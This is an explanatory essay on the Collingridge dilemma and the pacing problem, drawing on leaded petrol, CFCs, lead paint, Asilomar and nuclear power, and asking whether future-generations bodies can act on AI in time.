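# The Collingridge dilemma and whether future-generations bodies can keep pace with AI

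## What is the Collingridge dilemma, and what are future-generations bodies?

The Collingridge dilemma concerns when a society can control a technology. While a technology is new, people can change it fairly cheaply, but they know too little about the harm it will do to justify changing it. Once the harm is plain, the technology has usually spread so far that changing it takes years and a great deal of money. David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston in Birmingham, described this "dilemma of control" in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) defines the dilemma by quoting a sentence in which he describes the early ignorance and then adds that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

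The Collingridge dilemma combines an early information problem with a later power problem. The information problem is that nobody can know a technology's effects well until many people use it. The power problem is that a widely used technology is hard to change because of entrenchment, the process by which other technologies, investments, habits and interests come to depend on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, emphasizes the interests most. By the time people know which controls they would want, groups that benefit from the technology as it is have formed, and they obstruct change.

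Collingridge wrote that early on people do not know enough to *warrant* control, which is a weaker claim than saying they know nothing. How much evidence warrants a restriction depends on how much a society demands before restricting anything, so the information problem is partly about where the burden of proof lies.

### The motor car, in 1908 and later

Collingridge illustrated the dilemma with the car, an example the philosopher Marvin Croy summarises in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution, leaded petrol, the drain on oil reserves or the effects on social life. Those effects are now well known but very hard to change.

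An exchange in the British Parliament on 20 July 1908 gives some idea of what people could see about cars at the time (Hansard, 1908). Harold Cox complained to John Burns, the minister responsible for local government, that fast cars stirred up dust and destroyed the road surface. He asked Burns to consider banning from public roads any vehicle able to exceed fifteen miles an hour on the level. Another member wanted a compulsory mechanical governor, a device that holds an engine below a set speed. Burns turned both ideas down. A Royal Commission had already studied mechanical speed limits and decided against them, and he added that as an engineer he knew how people could tamper with governors. He had, however, granted most of the sixty-nine requests from local authorities for lower speed limits on particular roads, one of them for a limit of two miles an hour.

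The members were discussing controls on the harms they knew about, which were dust, worn roads and speed. Nobody in the exchange mentioned exhaust fumes or the supply of oil, and nobody could have mentioned leaded petrol, because companies only began adding lead to fuel in the 1920s. A member for Glasgow suggested tarring all the roads, "seeing that it is impossible to do away with motor cars entirely". Tar would settle the dust, but it would also make the roads better for faster and heavier traffic, and so would have helped to bring on harms that people could not yet see.

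The exchange also makes the example a little less neat than in Croy's summary. The car was supposed to be easy to change in 1908, but Burns evidently did not find it so. He faced an adverse report and a device that drivers could defeat. The number of registered motor vehicles in the United States was also rising fast, from about 8,000 in 1900 to almost 500,000 in 1910. Perhaps the car had been easy to change some years earlier, when there was even less evidence to act on.

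Road deaths in the United States peaked in the 1970s at an average of more than 50,000 a year, according to *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* in Issues in Science and Technology. By then individual deaths were no longer news, because the public had come to accept the risk as part of getting around. This is a less obvious form of the power problem, since car makers don't have to lobby against a change that voters have stopped asking for. Better technology and pressure from safety campaigners then brought deaths down until the end of the century, even as Americans drove more miles. Late control was possible, but it came after decades of deaths and left the country as dependent on cars as before, which roughly fits the description "costly and slow".

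### What Collingridge was asking

Collingridge was active from the late 1970s to the early 1990s in what is now called science and technology studies, which examines how societies produce technologies and live with them. Genus and Stirling report that he considered "can we control our technology?" one of the most pressing questions of his time. The "social control" in his title refers to his aim of giving people usually left out of decisions about technology a say in which way it develops, and taking some of that say away from the firms, ministries and experts who already had it. His cases included nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. In each of these, a few organisations had committed early to something big and inflexible.

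Collingridge started from two conditions, which Croy quotes. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people have to know that it has or will have them, and be able to change the technology to prevent them. The dilemma is that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time.

Collingridge thought most attempts to escape the dilemma addressed the first condition, by trying to improve prediction. The standard tool was, and still is, Bayesian decision theory, which involves assigning each possible outcome a probability and a value, then choosing the option with the highest expected value. He thought this was hopeless for new technologies, because people can only assign probabilities to outcomes they can list, and the 1908 list would not have included leaded petrol. In his terms, the people deciding are acting under ignorance, not under risk as the theory assumes. He drew on the philosopher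 Karl Popper's view that people will always make mistakes and do best to look for them. Collingridge therefore focused on the second condition and asked how to make decisions that people can easily undo.

The dilemma has become much more famous than the rest of Collingridge's work. Genus and Stirling find that writers on responsible innovation, a framework that asks researchers to anticipate and respond to the effects of their work, constantly cite the dilemma but rarely engage with the arguments around it. Quoted alone, it can make technology seem impossible to control, but Collingridge presented it as the problem that the rest of his book was meant to solve.

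### How strong a claim is it?

Collingridge never wrote his dilemma out as a formal argument, but Croy did. In Croy's version, people try to control a technology either by predicting its consequences early or by reacting to them as they unfold. Both approaches fail, the first because the predictions are unreliable and the second because the technology is rigid by then.

The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to resist it has to reject a premise. Croy himself objects to the sharp choice between complete ignorance and complete rigidity. He argues that most technologies are in neither state, and that people can predict their effects to some degree. For example, he says nobody in 1990 could foresee everything that would follow from the electric car, but after eighty years of petrol cars people could foresee far more than anyone could about the car in 1908. Croy complains that Collingridge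 gives no guidance on how new a technology has to be before the information problem applies in full. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, similarly complain that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean.

Liebert and Schmidt also identify three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge, and who has the power to act. The last seems to me the most doubtful.

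Engineers and funders make choices throughout a technology's development, but the Collingridge dilemma is framed around politicians trying to steer it from outside. Liebert and Schmidt add that much modern research has a declared purpose from the start, so people can argue about that purpose early, even while the consequences are unknown.

These objections weaken the dilemma but don't refute it. Collingridge said only that control is difficult and "not rarely impossible", so it can sometimes succeed. A fair reading is that knowledge about a technology and the technology's rigidity both grow gradually, and that the prospects for control depend on which grows faster.

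### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the tendency of law and public bodies to change more slowly than the technology they deal with. It is often discussed alongside the dilemma, and some writers treat the two as the same thing. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects the main arguments for it. In his chapter, Gary Marchant argues first that legislators write laws as though technology and society stood still. For instance, the US Congress tied a set of clean-air requirements to a particular ozone standard and made no allowance for the standard changing, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to keep updating it. He also argues that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower in recent decades, while computing power and biological knowledge have grown exponentially.

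The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses is more sceptical. She argues in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* that people who say the law cannot "keep up" rarely explain what that would mean, and that most new technologies do not require the law to change. Killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly invented device. She grants in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) that technological change often gives rise to legal difficulties. But it follows from her argument that identifying a gap requires finding a case where the existing rules give a bad answer or none, and that comparing the number of new inventions with the number of new statutes is a poor measure.

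The difference between the two problems is easier to see with some symbols. Let *K* be the time at which a technology's harm becomes clear, and *E* the time at which the technology becomes too entrenched to change at a reasonable cost, both counted from its introduction. Let *L* be the time to act, from the first sign of a problem to a change in what governments or firms do. A society that waits for clear evidence then acts in time only if

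*K* + *L* < *E*.

The Collingridge dilemma is the claim that knowledge of a technology's effects (*K*) tends to come late and entrenchment (*E*) early, leaving little or no time between them. The pacing problem concerns how long institutions take to respond (*L*) compared with the speed of the technology.

Suppose the harm from a technology becomes clear in year ten and the technology becomes too hard to change in year twelve. A legislature that needs one year to act will succeed, but one that needs five will fail. This is a pacing problem, which faster lawmaking would solve. But if the technology becomes too hard to change in year eight, before the harm is clear, even a legislature that could pass a law overnight would fail. For example, even if John Burns had enacted Cox's speed limit the next morning, it would have done nothing about leaded petrol.

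(Real cases are messier. Harm comes to light in pieces and costs rise gradually, so *K* and *E* are rough periods more than dates.)

A slow legislature makes the dilemma worse because it uses up whatever gap there is between *K* and *E*. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes the pacing problem as compounding the dilemma. If a technology goes through the same stages twice as fast, *K* and *E* both halve, and so does the gap between them, but *L* stays the same. Institutions that were quick enough for one technology can therefore be too slow for the next, even if they work at the same speed as before.

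The dilemma also contributes to the delay. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* points out that regulators often wait on purpose. A technology's risks emerge only once it has a reasonable share of the market, and if a regulator starts writing rules at the first signs of growth, the product may die before the rules are ready. Some of the apparent slowness is therefore a sensible response to the information problem, though it is hard to tell from outside how much.

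A legislature could act before the harm is clear, but it would be guessing. An article in Lawfare describes lawmakers as choosing between premature regulation and endless study, and considers premature regulation more damaging. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further and disputes that rapid technological change calls for equally rapid lawmaking. Both argue against hurry, but they offer little help to lawmakers who wait, learn of a serious harm, and find it is too late to change anything.

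### Future-generations bodies

The people with the most at stake in a slow-moving harm are often not yet born when others make decisions about it. They cannot vote, lobby or go to court, and a politician who faces an election in four years has little to gain by looking after them. A future-generations body is a public office, commission or committee charged with representing them in present decisions. Nobody can ask the unborn what they want, but in practice such bodies mostly defend things that almost anyone would need, such as a livable climate, and press governments to look further ahead.

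Future-generations bodies take several forms. Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future, made up of its own members, since 1993. Germany's parliament has an advisory council on sustainable development. Israel created a commissioner attached to its parliament in 2001 but never replaced the first person to hold the post. Hungary's parliament elected an ombudsman for future generations in 2008, with powers to investigate complaints, but the country later merged the job into its general ombudsman's office. The leading current example is the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, created by the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act in 2015. The Commissioner advises public bodies, reviews how well they take account of the long term, and makes recommendations. Public bodies that don't follow a recommendation must publicly explain why, but the Commissioner cannot veto their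 decisions or fine anyone.

Most of these bodies grew out of concern for the environment, though Finland's committee is something of an exception because assessing technology has long been part of its work. In 1987, the United Nations' Brundtland Commission popularized sustainable development, the idea that people should meet their own needs without leaving later generations unable to meet theirs. The Welsh Act uses nearly the same words. Forests, fisheries and the climate mostly change over decades, so an office that studies them can spend a year or two on a report without the subject changing much. For such work, it is reasonable to have a review cycle, the interval at which a body reports or makes recommendations, of several years.

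AI leaves much less time to act. Carvão and colleagues cite research finding that generative AI spread faster than policy developed, and that many of its risks became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely. In the terms used above, *K* may have come after AI was already substantially entrenched. A future-generations body has more reason than most institutions to care about a technology before its harms are obvious, and it doesn't have to fight elections. But its *L* includes its own review cycle, plus the time a government takes to respond to advice it is free to reject. It is unclear whether a body that works in cycles of years can act on AI while AI is still easy to shape.

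## Does the history of technology bear the dilemma out?

The car is only one example, and a rather convenient one. A case would count against the dilemma if people foresaw a serious harm while the technology was still new, or if they learned of the harm late but still changed the technology quickly and at modest cost. There are examples of both. Other cases seem to fit the dilemma because control came decades late, but ignorance explains little of the delay.

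### Why technologies become hard to change

Collingridge considered entrenchment only one of several obstacles to late control. Genus and Stirling discuss the others, which they think writers on responsible innovation tend to overlook: competition, the "hedging circle", the dogmatism of experts, and scale.

Leaded petrol became entrenched partly because many engines came to depend on it. Once American refiners were adding lead to petrol, car makers could build engines that compressed the fuel harder. Many of those engines ran badly without lead, so anyone who later wanted to remove it had to consider the engines too.

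The economist Brian Arthur published a model in 1989 in which something similar happens even though nobody lobbies for anything. People choose one after another between two technologies, A and B. Some naturally prefer A and others B, and they arrive in random order. Each technology also becomes more useful as more people adopt it, because makers improve it and other firms sell parts and repairs for it. Arthur called this increasing returns to adoption. Take someone who naturally prefers A by an amount *d*, and who gains *r* from each earlier adopter of whichever technology they choose. If *a* people have already adopted A and *b* people have adopted B, the newcomer picks A only if

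*r*(*b* − *a*) < *d*.

Suppose *d* is 10 and *r* is 1. Once B leads by more than ten users, even people who naturally prefer A choose B, so B's lead can only grow. Which technology gets that far ahead depends on chance, and it may be the one that would have served people worse in the long run. The model also gives a rough estimate of the cost of late control. To get the next person who prefers A to choose it, a government would have to pay a little over *r*(*b* − *a*) − *d*. That expression equals 1 when B leads by eleven users and 990 when it leads by a thousand.

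One of Arthur's examples was nuclear power. American utilities settled almost entirely on reactors cooled with ordinary water, a design engineers had adapted from a compact unit for the submarine *Nautilus*. Other economists, notably Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, have replied that harmful lock-in is rare because somebody can usually make money by organising a switch to a better technology. This objection is fair where users bear the harm themselves, but weaker for pollution, because nobody makes much money by preventing harm to strangers.

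Collingridge thought competition often eliminates alternatives, though one might expect it to preserve them. If every firm or country assumes that one technology will dominate, they all compete to improve it, and exploring a different one feels like falling behind.

In the hedging circle, which Collingridge described in his work on energy planning, planners forecast how much electricity people will want in ten or fifteen years. They fear blackouts more than waste, so they forecast generously. The power stations they know how to build are large and slow to finish, so they have to order them now. When the stations open, electricity is plentiful, and consumers use more of it until demand meets the supply. The forecast then looks correct, and the planners do the same again. Energy efficiency and small local generators never get a proper trial, because the planners consider only the consequences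 of having too little power.

The circle can break, however, because extra supply evidently doesn't create its own demand when customers are short of money. In the 2013 chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner describe what happened to American nuclear power in the 1970s. By September 1974, utilities had 191 nuclear plants under construction, under review, on order or announced, and had delayed 57 of them by a year or more. Fourteen months later they had deferred 122 and cancelled nine. Inflation had made borrowing for construction expensive, the economy had slumped, and demand for electricity was growing much more slowly than the experts had expected.

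The same episode is better evidence for what Collingridge said about scale. He judged a technology's scale by how long it takes to build, how large each unit is, how much capital it needs, and whether it depends on special infrastructure. Large technologies can be cheap to run if the original decision was right, but a wrong decision is slow to correct and has a high control cost, his term for the cost of remedying it. A utility that had ordered a reactor based on a 1970 forecast could not turn it into a smaller plant in 1975.

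The remaining issue is the dogmatism of experts. Collingridge thought that experts who work for large organisations tend to be too optimistic about their employers' technology, and that the problem is worst where a few people dominate a field. Genus and Stirling call this the "Kehoe" problem, after the toxicologist Robert Kehoe, who was the main authority on lead in the environment for several decades.

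### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors was selling fewer cars than Ford and wanted to offer a more powerful engine, but the engine "knocked", meaning that the petrol ignited too soon. The company's chief chemist, Thomas Midgley, found that tetraethyl lead prevented this. Physicians had known since Roman times that lead damages the mind. As Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (2013), a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would collect along busy streets. The Surgeon General asked the company whether it had considered public health. Midgley answered that it had given the question very serious thought, "although no actual experimental data has been taken".

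In 1924 at least eleven workers died at the plants and laboratories that handled tetraethyl lead, some of them after violent hallucinations. New York State banned leaded petrol, and the Surgeon General called a conference in Washington for May 1925. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted there that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. His prediction was more or less the dilemma that Collingridge published fifty-five years later.

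There was some information problem, because Henderson could not prove that leaded petrol would poison the public when hardly anyone had been breathing its fumes for long. But the experts had a specific and well-founded suspicion about a familiar poison, which was much more than anyone had about car exhaust in 1908. The conference was essentially an argument about the burden of proof. The health experts wanted the industry to show that the product was safe. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and its partners had set up to make the additive, called it an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments.

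The meeting lasted less than seven hours. A committee then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that wider use might prove more dangerous and urged the government to pay for long-term studies, which the Public Health Service never carried out. For the next forty years, the Ethyl Corporation and General Motors paid for all the research on the additive.

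Kehoe did much of this research, in a laboratory that Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors had founded with a gift of $130,000. In his early studies he compared workers who handled the lead compound with other workers in the same plant, whom he treated as unexposed. He found lead in both groups and concluded that lead was naturally present in people and could not be harming them much. Critics pointed out that everyone in the plant was breathing the fumes. He then went to a remote farming village outside Mexico City, found lead in the villagers too, and took this as proof that he was right.

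In 1965 Clair Patterson, the geochemist who had worked out the age of the Earth, showed what was wrong with this. His work had required extremely clean samples, and he kept finding lead in them. He and his colleagues measured lead in old ice from Greenland and in ancient mummies, and estimated that modern people carried some 600 times as much as their pre-industrial ancestors. The Mexican villagers' lead levels were typical for the twentieth century but far above natural levels. Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. After Patterson turned down research money from Ethyl, the Public Health Service did not renew its contract with him and the American Petroleum Institute ended its own.

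Kehoe may well have believed what he said. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, calls him the lead industry's "designated spokesman", but a sincere scientist with a bad control group could have had the same effect if nobody else had the money to check his results. In the previous section's terms, his laboratory delayed *K*, the time at which the harm becomes clear, while *E*, the time at which the technology becomes too entrenched, approached. By the mid-1930s at least 70% of American petrol contained lead. The two halves of the dilemma can therefore be linked, because whoever profits from an entrenched technology may also control what people find out about it.

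Lead also had alternatives. Midgley himself drove to an engineers' meeting in 1921 on a fuel blend containing 30% alcohol, which he praised as clean-burning. Alcohol made from farm waste was still expensive. But once General Motors had invested in lead, he and his employer denied that any alternative existed, and by the 1960s the industry's historians had stopped mentioning the alternatives.

Control came in good part because of a split between companies. General Motors had sold its interest in Ethyl in 1962. In 1970 it announced it would fit catalytic converters to its cars to meet new clean-air rules. Lead ruins the platinum in a converter. The Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule in 1973 to cut the lead in all petrol. Lead producers sued and won, then lost on appeal in 1976.

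After that, change was fast. Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead going into American petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. The cost also seems to have been bearable. The industry had claimed in a newspaper advertisement that removing the lead would waste a million barrels of oil a day, but the agency estimated 30,000. Collingridge described late control as "costly and slow", but here it was mainly slow. Most of the delay came before the decision, which refineries could carry out quite easily.

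According to the website Environmental History, leaded petrol disappeared from the American market in 1986 and Europe banned it in 2000. However, a complete American ban on its sale for road vehicles only took effect in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. The Nation (2000) estimated that about 68 million young children in the United States had toxic exposures to lead from petrol between 1927 and 1987.

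### CFCs and lead paint

Midgley also invented chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators and later in spray cans. Chemists valued CFCs because they didn't burn or poison anyone. The information problem was real in this case, because when companies began selling CFCs around 1930, nobody knew enough about the upper atmosphere to suspect that they did harm. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift up to the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, and release chlorine that destroys it. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Governments agreed on international limits in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996, and developing countries did so by 2010.

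CFCs had been in use for more than forty years when the warning came, so they should have been very hard to remove. Removing them was easier because a fairly small number of companies made them, and the largest, DuPont, came to support international limits and could expect to sell the substitutes. The discovery in 1985 of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica also gave the public something definite to worry about. Still, the hole probably won't close until the 2060s, because CFCs stay in the air for decades.

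Countries had much the same evidence about lead paint but acted at very different times. An Australian doctor connected it with the poisoning of ten children in 1892, and American doctors reported a child's death from it in 1914. Needleman and Gee date the bans in Europe and Australia to between 1909 and the 1930s, and note that they were mainly meant to protect painters, not children. The United States did not ban lead paint on interior surfaces until 1971. A lack of knowledge cannot explain the American delay, because other governments already had that knowledge.

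| Case | Early warning | First lasting legal control | End of ordinary sale | Years from warning to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead paint, much of Europe and Australia | 1892 | From 1909 | By the 1930s | Roughly 17 to 47 |
| Lead paint indoors, United States | 1914 | 1971 | 1971 | 57 |
| Leaded petrol, United States | 1922 | 1973 | About 1986 | 64 |
| CFCs, rich countries | 1974 | 1978 | 1996 | 22 |

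The dates of the warnings are debatable. If a warning about leaded petrol requires proof of public harm, not just well-founded suspicion, it could be dated to Patterson in 1965. That gives a delay of about twenty years, close to the figure for CFCs. But using this date would understate the industry's responsibility, because its control over the research was part of the reason the proof came late.

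### Ignorance or interest?

The largest collection of such cases is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the second of two volumes. The first, from 2001, covered hazards since 1896. For each case, the contributors asked when the first plausible warning came, what people did about it, and what losses resulted from acting or failing to act. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, some of the first volume's fourteen cases involved scientific uncertainty or real surprises, while in others people ignored clear evidence of a hazard.

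The second volume is similarly mixed. According to PreventionWeb's summary, some companies hid or ignored evidence of risk to protect short-term profits, and some scientists played risks down, occasionally under pressure from vested interests. But five of the stories show the benefits of responding quickly to an early warning.

These studies are good evidence that harmful technologies often had early critics who were right, but poor evidence of how often early critics are right, because the editors began with hazards that had turned out to be real. For every Henderson, several other professors may have warned just as confidently about something harmless. A government that acted on all these warnings would have banned many useful things.

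Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how common such mistakes are. They searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases where critics said that governments had regulated a harmless activity. They then checked each case against scientific reviews. They counted it as a "regulatory false positive" only if a government had actually taken measures against the suspected risk and later evidence had shown with at least "high confidence", meaning a probability of 67% or more, that the risk did not exist.

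Only four of the 88 passed. One was a warning label that the United States required on the sweetener saccharin in 1977. Another was the government's response to southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease that it wrongly expected to return in 1971. The third was American regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation, which kills germs. The fourth was President Ford's decision in 1976 to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu after an outbreak among soldiers at Fort Dix. Health workers vaccinated about 40 million people, some of whom died as a result, and the epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until a pandemic looked more likely, but the advisory committee never properly discussed this option.

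About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, acid rain among them. For another third, the evidence was still unsettled. The rest were mostly alarms that no government had acted on, or ones where critics had looked at only one of several risks.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. In their count, four of the 88 false alarms alleged by critics of regulation held up, which suggests that these critics are too quick to claim one. However, the count doesn't show what share of all precautionary rules were mistaken. Finding that share would require starting from a list of rules.

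A critic on Cambridge Network also complained that the definition leaves a lot out. For example, the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine doesn't count because no government restricted the vaccine, even though fewer parents in Britain had their children vaccinated. Mobile phones went into the unsettled group, but a later review, commissioned by the World Health Organization and published in 2024, found that they probably don't cause brain cancer. Presumably some, but not all, of the other unsettled cases will also turn out to be harmless.

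These cases don't cleanly separate ignorance from interest. With CFCs, ignorance explains the first forty years, and interest some of the next twenty. With leaded petrol, interest kept people ignorant. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the law professor Edward Parson describes a related idea from the ecologist Donald Ludwig and his colleagues, who studied fisheries. Nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can safely catch, and there is always political pressure to respond to that doubt by allowing a larger catch. So a fishery can collapse even though it has laws to protect it and nobody has hidden anything.

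### Asilomar

Recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, is the best-known case of scientists holding back research before it had done any harm. Biologists first managed it in the early 1970s, and some worried that a bacterium carrying, say, genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments. About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next.

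They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that depended on how dangerous each experiment seemed. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed cabinets, and others were biological, such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned the scheme into official guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years, as experience built up and nobody fell ill.

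Asilomar addressed the risk of laboratory accidents and little else. The organisers deliberately left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings. The American guidelines bound scientists who took federal money, while private companies followed them voluntarily. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union had begun a secret weapons programme that used the new genetics, which shows that a voluntary agreement among researchers could do little about people who intended harm.

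Parson groups recombinant DNA with two other research scares, one over experiments that made dangerous flu viruses more transmissible and one over particle colliders that a few physicists feared might destroy the Earth. In all three, knowledge of the risk was about as poor as it could be, but control was easy because governments paid for most of the research and the scientists belonged to a small community and knew one another. There were also no customers yet and hardly any investors. This partly fits the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, because the technology was easy to control while it was new. But Collingridge thought people would not know enough at that stage to justify control, and the biologists decided that a plausible worry was enough to justify it.

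It is harder to tell whether they were right. Parson admits that these cases may show either good risk management or a lucky gamble. A third possibility is that the experiments Berg wanted to postpone were harmless all along. If so, the mistake delayed some laboratories by a year or two, which is a small harm compared with sixty years of leaded petrol.

### Objections to the dilemma

Ron Johnston objected in 1984 that Collingridge treats technology and society as separate things, as though society had to deal with a finished machine that arrived from outside. Asle Kiran made a similar complaint in 2012, in an article about telecare in Dutch homes. On this view, engineers, patients, firms and officials work out what a technology is for while they develop it, so there is no single early moment when somebody could "control" it. In a 1985 reply quoted by Genus and Stirling, Collingridge said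 that the story of technology "obviously involves its social and institutional aspects as well".

They find the reply somewhat defensive, but it has some force, because in the hedging circle planners, power stations and consumers shape one another. The objection works better against the short version of the dilemma that people usually quote, which mentions only a technology and somebody who wants to control it. The objection also matters in practice, because if the people who build and use a technology can change it, control does not have to wait for a legislature. The biologists at Asilomar were insiders of this kind, and General Motors was too, in a way.

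In 2019, Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek pointed out a different problem, which is that a technology can change the values people use to judge it. They studied online comments about Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in camera and screen, and found people rethinking what privacy meant to them when anyone they met might be filming. An early judgment may therefore rest on values that people will no longer hold once they are used to the technology, and a late judgment on values that the technology has helped to form. Kudina and Verbeek suggest watching closely how the first users and bystanders talk about a technology while both it and their opinions are still changing.

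This makes the dilemma worse in one respect, because even if people in 1908 had foreseen every consequence, they would not have known how people in 1970 would feel about them. The public's acceptance of road deaths, described earlier, might be an example. It matters less for harms such as brain damage in children, which no generation is likely to approve of. But even the idea of what counts as damage shifted. In the 1960s American health officials treated 60 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood as the level for concern in a child, and researchers have since found effects at 5. When Needleman reported in 1979 that lead exposure was associated with a loss of about five IQ points, the industry called the difference small, which is partly a value judgement.

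A third group of critics argues that knowledge and control can overlap. Liebert and Schmidt think the dilemma assumes that technology moves in a straight line from laboratory to market. They would replace central control with "shaping", in which researchers and other participants adjust a project's direction as they learn. They do not expect this to remove the dilemma completely.

Parson makes the case in more detail, drawing on about forty years of managing environmental and safety risks. He argues that industrial democracies have done much better than the dilemma suggests. He identifies three kinds of risk that they have managed well, including research risks such as recombinant DNA and new technologies that do harm in familiar ways. A new engine, for example, still emits gases whose behaviour chemists understand, so regulators can predict much of the harm without understanding the engine.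 Regulation of this second kind of risk usually arrives late, and its supporters often fail in their first attempt or two. But they tend to win as the pollution grows and the means of reducing it improve. Parson counts this as success only if the environment can tolerate the delay.

His remaining example is more provocative, because Collingridge considered nuclear power the clearest case of the dilemma. In nuclear power and civil aviation, the chance of a rare disaster is hard to calculate, but a few competent organisations run the equipment and everyone agrees that a disaster would be dreadful, so these organisations build in several layers of protection. Parson cites an estimate of about 4,000 eventual cancer deaths from Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident, and compares it with 13,200 deaths a year from the pollution of American coal-fired power stations in 2010. On these figures, replacing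 the American coal plants with Soviet reactors would save lives even if there were three accidents like Chernobyl every year.

This is a strong answer to fears about accidents, but it doesn't really answer Collingridge, who objected to nuclear power largely because it was inflexible. The cancelled orders of the 1970s support his objection, and Parson himself doesn't count nuclear waste or the spread of weapons material as part of the success.

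Parson also describes three kinds of risk that governments have handled badly. In the first, scientists discover a new way of doing harm, as with CFCs. They disagree at first in good faith, industry joins the dispute for other reasons, and regulators may need new powers. In the second, the harm depends on how people choose to use a technology, as with smartphones and driving. The third involves loosely defined technologies, in which he includes nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, where one name covers so many different activities that rules are easily mistargeted. For these harder cases he recommends taking more speculative risks seriously and restricting some things earlier, on weaker evidence, under rules that officials can later tighten or loosen. He accepts that this would give technical experts more power. Given Kehoe's example, that is a serious drawback unless the experts have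 more than one source of funding.

### A law, a tendency or a warning?

The dilemma is probably a tendency rather than a law. Biologists held back recombinant DNA research before it had hurt anyone, and governments phased out CFCs after two generations had relied on them. Nobody knows how strong the tendency is, because nobody has taken a representative sample of technologies and counted how many fit it. Collingridge mostly studied failures, and the European Environment Agency began with known hazards.

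In these cases, delay was long where very many people used the product and its sellers also funded the research. Leaded petrol met both conditions, and it took 64 years to remove even though lead was long known to be poisonous. CFCs caused a harm nobody had imagined, which should have been harder to deal with, but independent scientists discovered and published it, and removal took 22 years. This suggests that the novelty of a harm matters less than Collingridge's dilemma implies, and that it matters more who can look for the harm and whether they are free to report it.

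The dilemma is sound as a warning, but a warning is not enough. Henderson gave the warning in 1925, before most drivers had bought any leaded petrol, to officials who had the power to keep it off the market. They decided to wait for better evidence but paid no one to collect it.

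## How should one decide before a technology's effects are known?

Collingridge advised people deciding about a new technology to put less effort into forecasting its effects and more into making choices they could easily correct. Economists thinking about wild land had reached a similar idea a few years earlier. Unlike Collingridge, they also worked out how much it is worth paying to keep a choice open.

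### Choices that are easy to correct

Collingridge called a decision corrigible if, were it mistaken, people would find out quickly and cheaply, the damage would be small, and they could end it quickly and cheaply. (AI researchers instead use the word for an AI system that accepts correction.)

Suppose a utility expects to need 1,000 megawatts of extra power in ten years. It can order one large plant now or build a 100-megawatt generator every year at a higher price per megawatt. After four years, demand stops growing. If the utility chose small generators, it stops ordering them and owns perhaps one or two more than it needs. If it chose the large plant, it has spent a lot of money on a plant that doesn't yet produce electricity, and must decide whether to finish it.

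The control cost, or the cost of correcting a mistake, is close to nothing for the small generators, while for the large plant it includes writing off a building site. Flexibility is the range of options a decision leaves open. A utility that builds one small generator a year can switch to insulating houses in any year. The small generators are also fairly insensitive to error, meaning that a utility that chose them wrongly ends up not much worse off than if it had chosen correctly. Controllability is how quickly, cheaply and effectively people can change a system's course. Genus and Stirling take it to include society's influence over a technology's overall direction, as well as the correction of particular errors. Where nobody can estimate the control cost in advance, Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs, because less money would be lost if the choice proved wrong.

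All of this helps only if somebody is looking for the mistake. Collingridge used "monitoring" to mean continually examining a decision's actual effects in order to find error. This is different from checking that a technology does its job. Leaded petrol would have passed that check every year because it stopped engines knocking.

Popper had argued that nobody can prove a scientific theory true, but people can find its errors. Collingridge extended this argument to decisions. He criticised the "justificationist" view that a decision is rational only if the people making it can fully justify it beforehand. Nobody can do that for a new technology, and officials who feel they must do it anyway have a reason to play down their doubts.

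Collingridge took the idea of small steps from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that governments do best to "muddle through" by making modest changes to what already exists, while the groups affected keep adjusting to one another. Many small changes can add up to a large one, but each is small enough to reverse. Collingridge concluded that societies ought to avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps.

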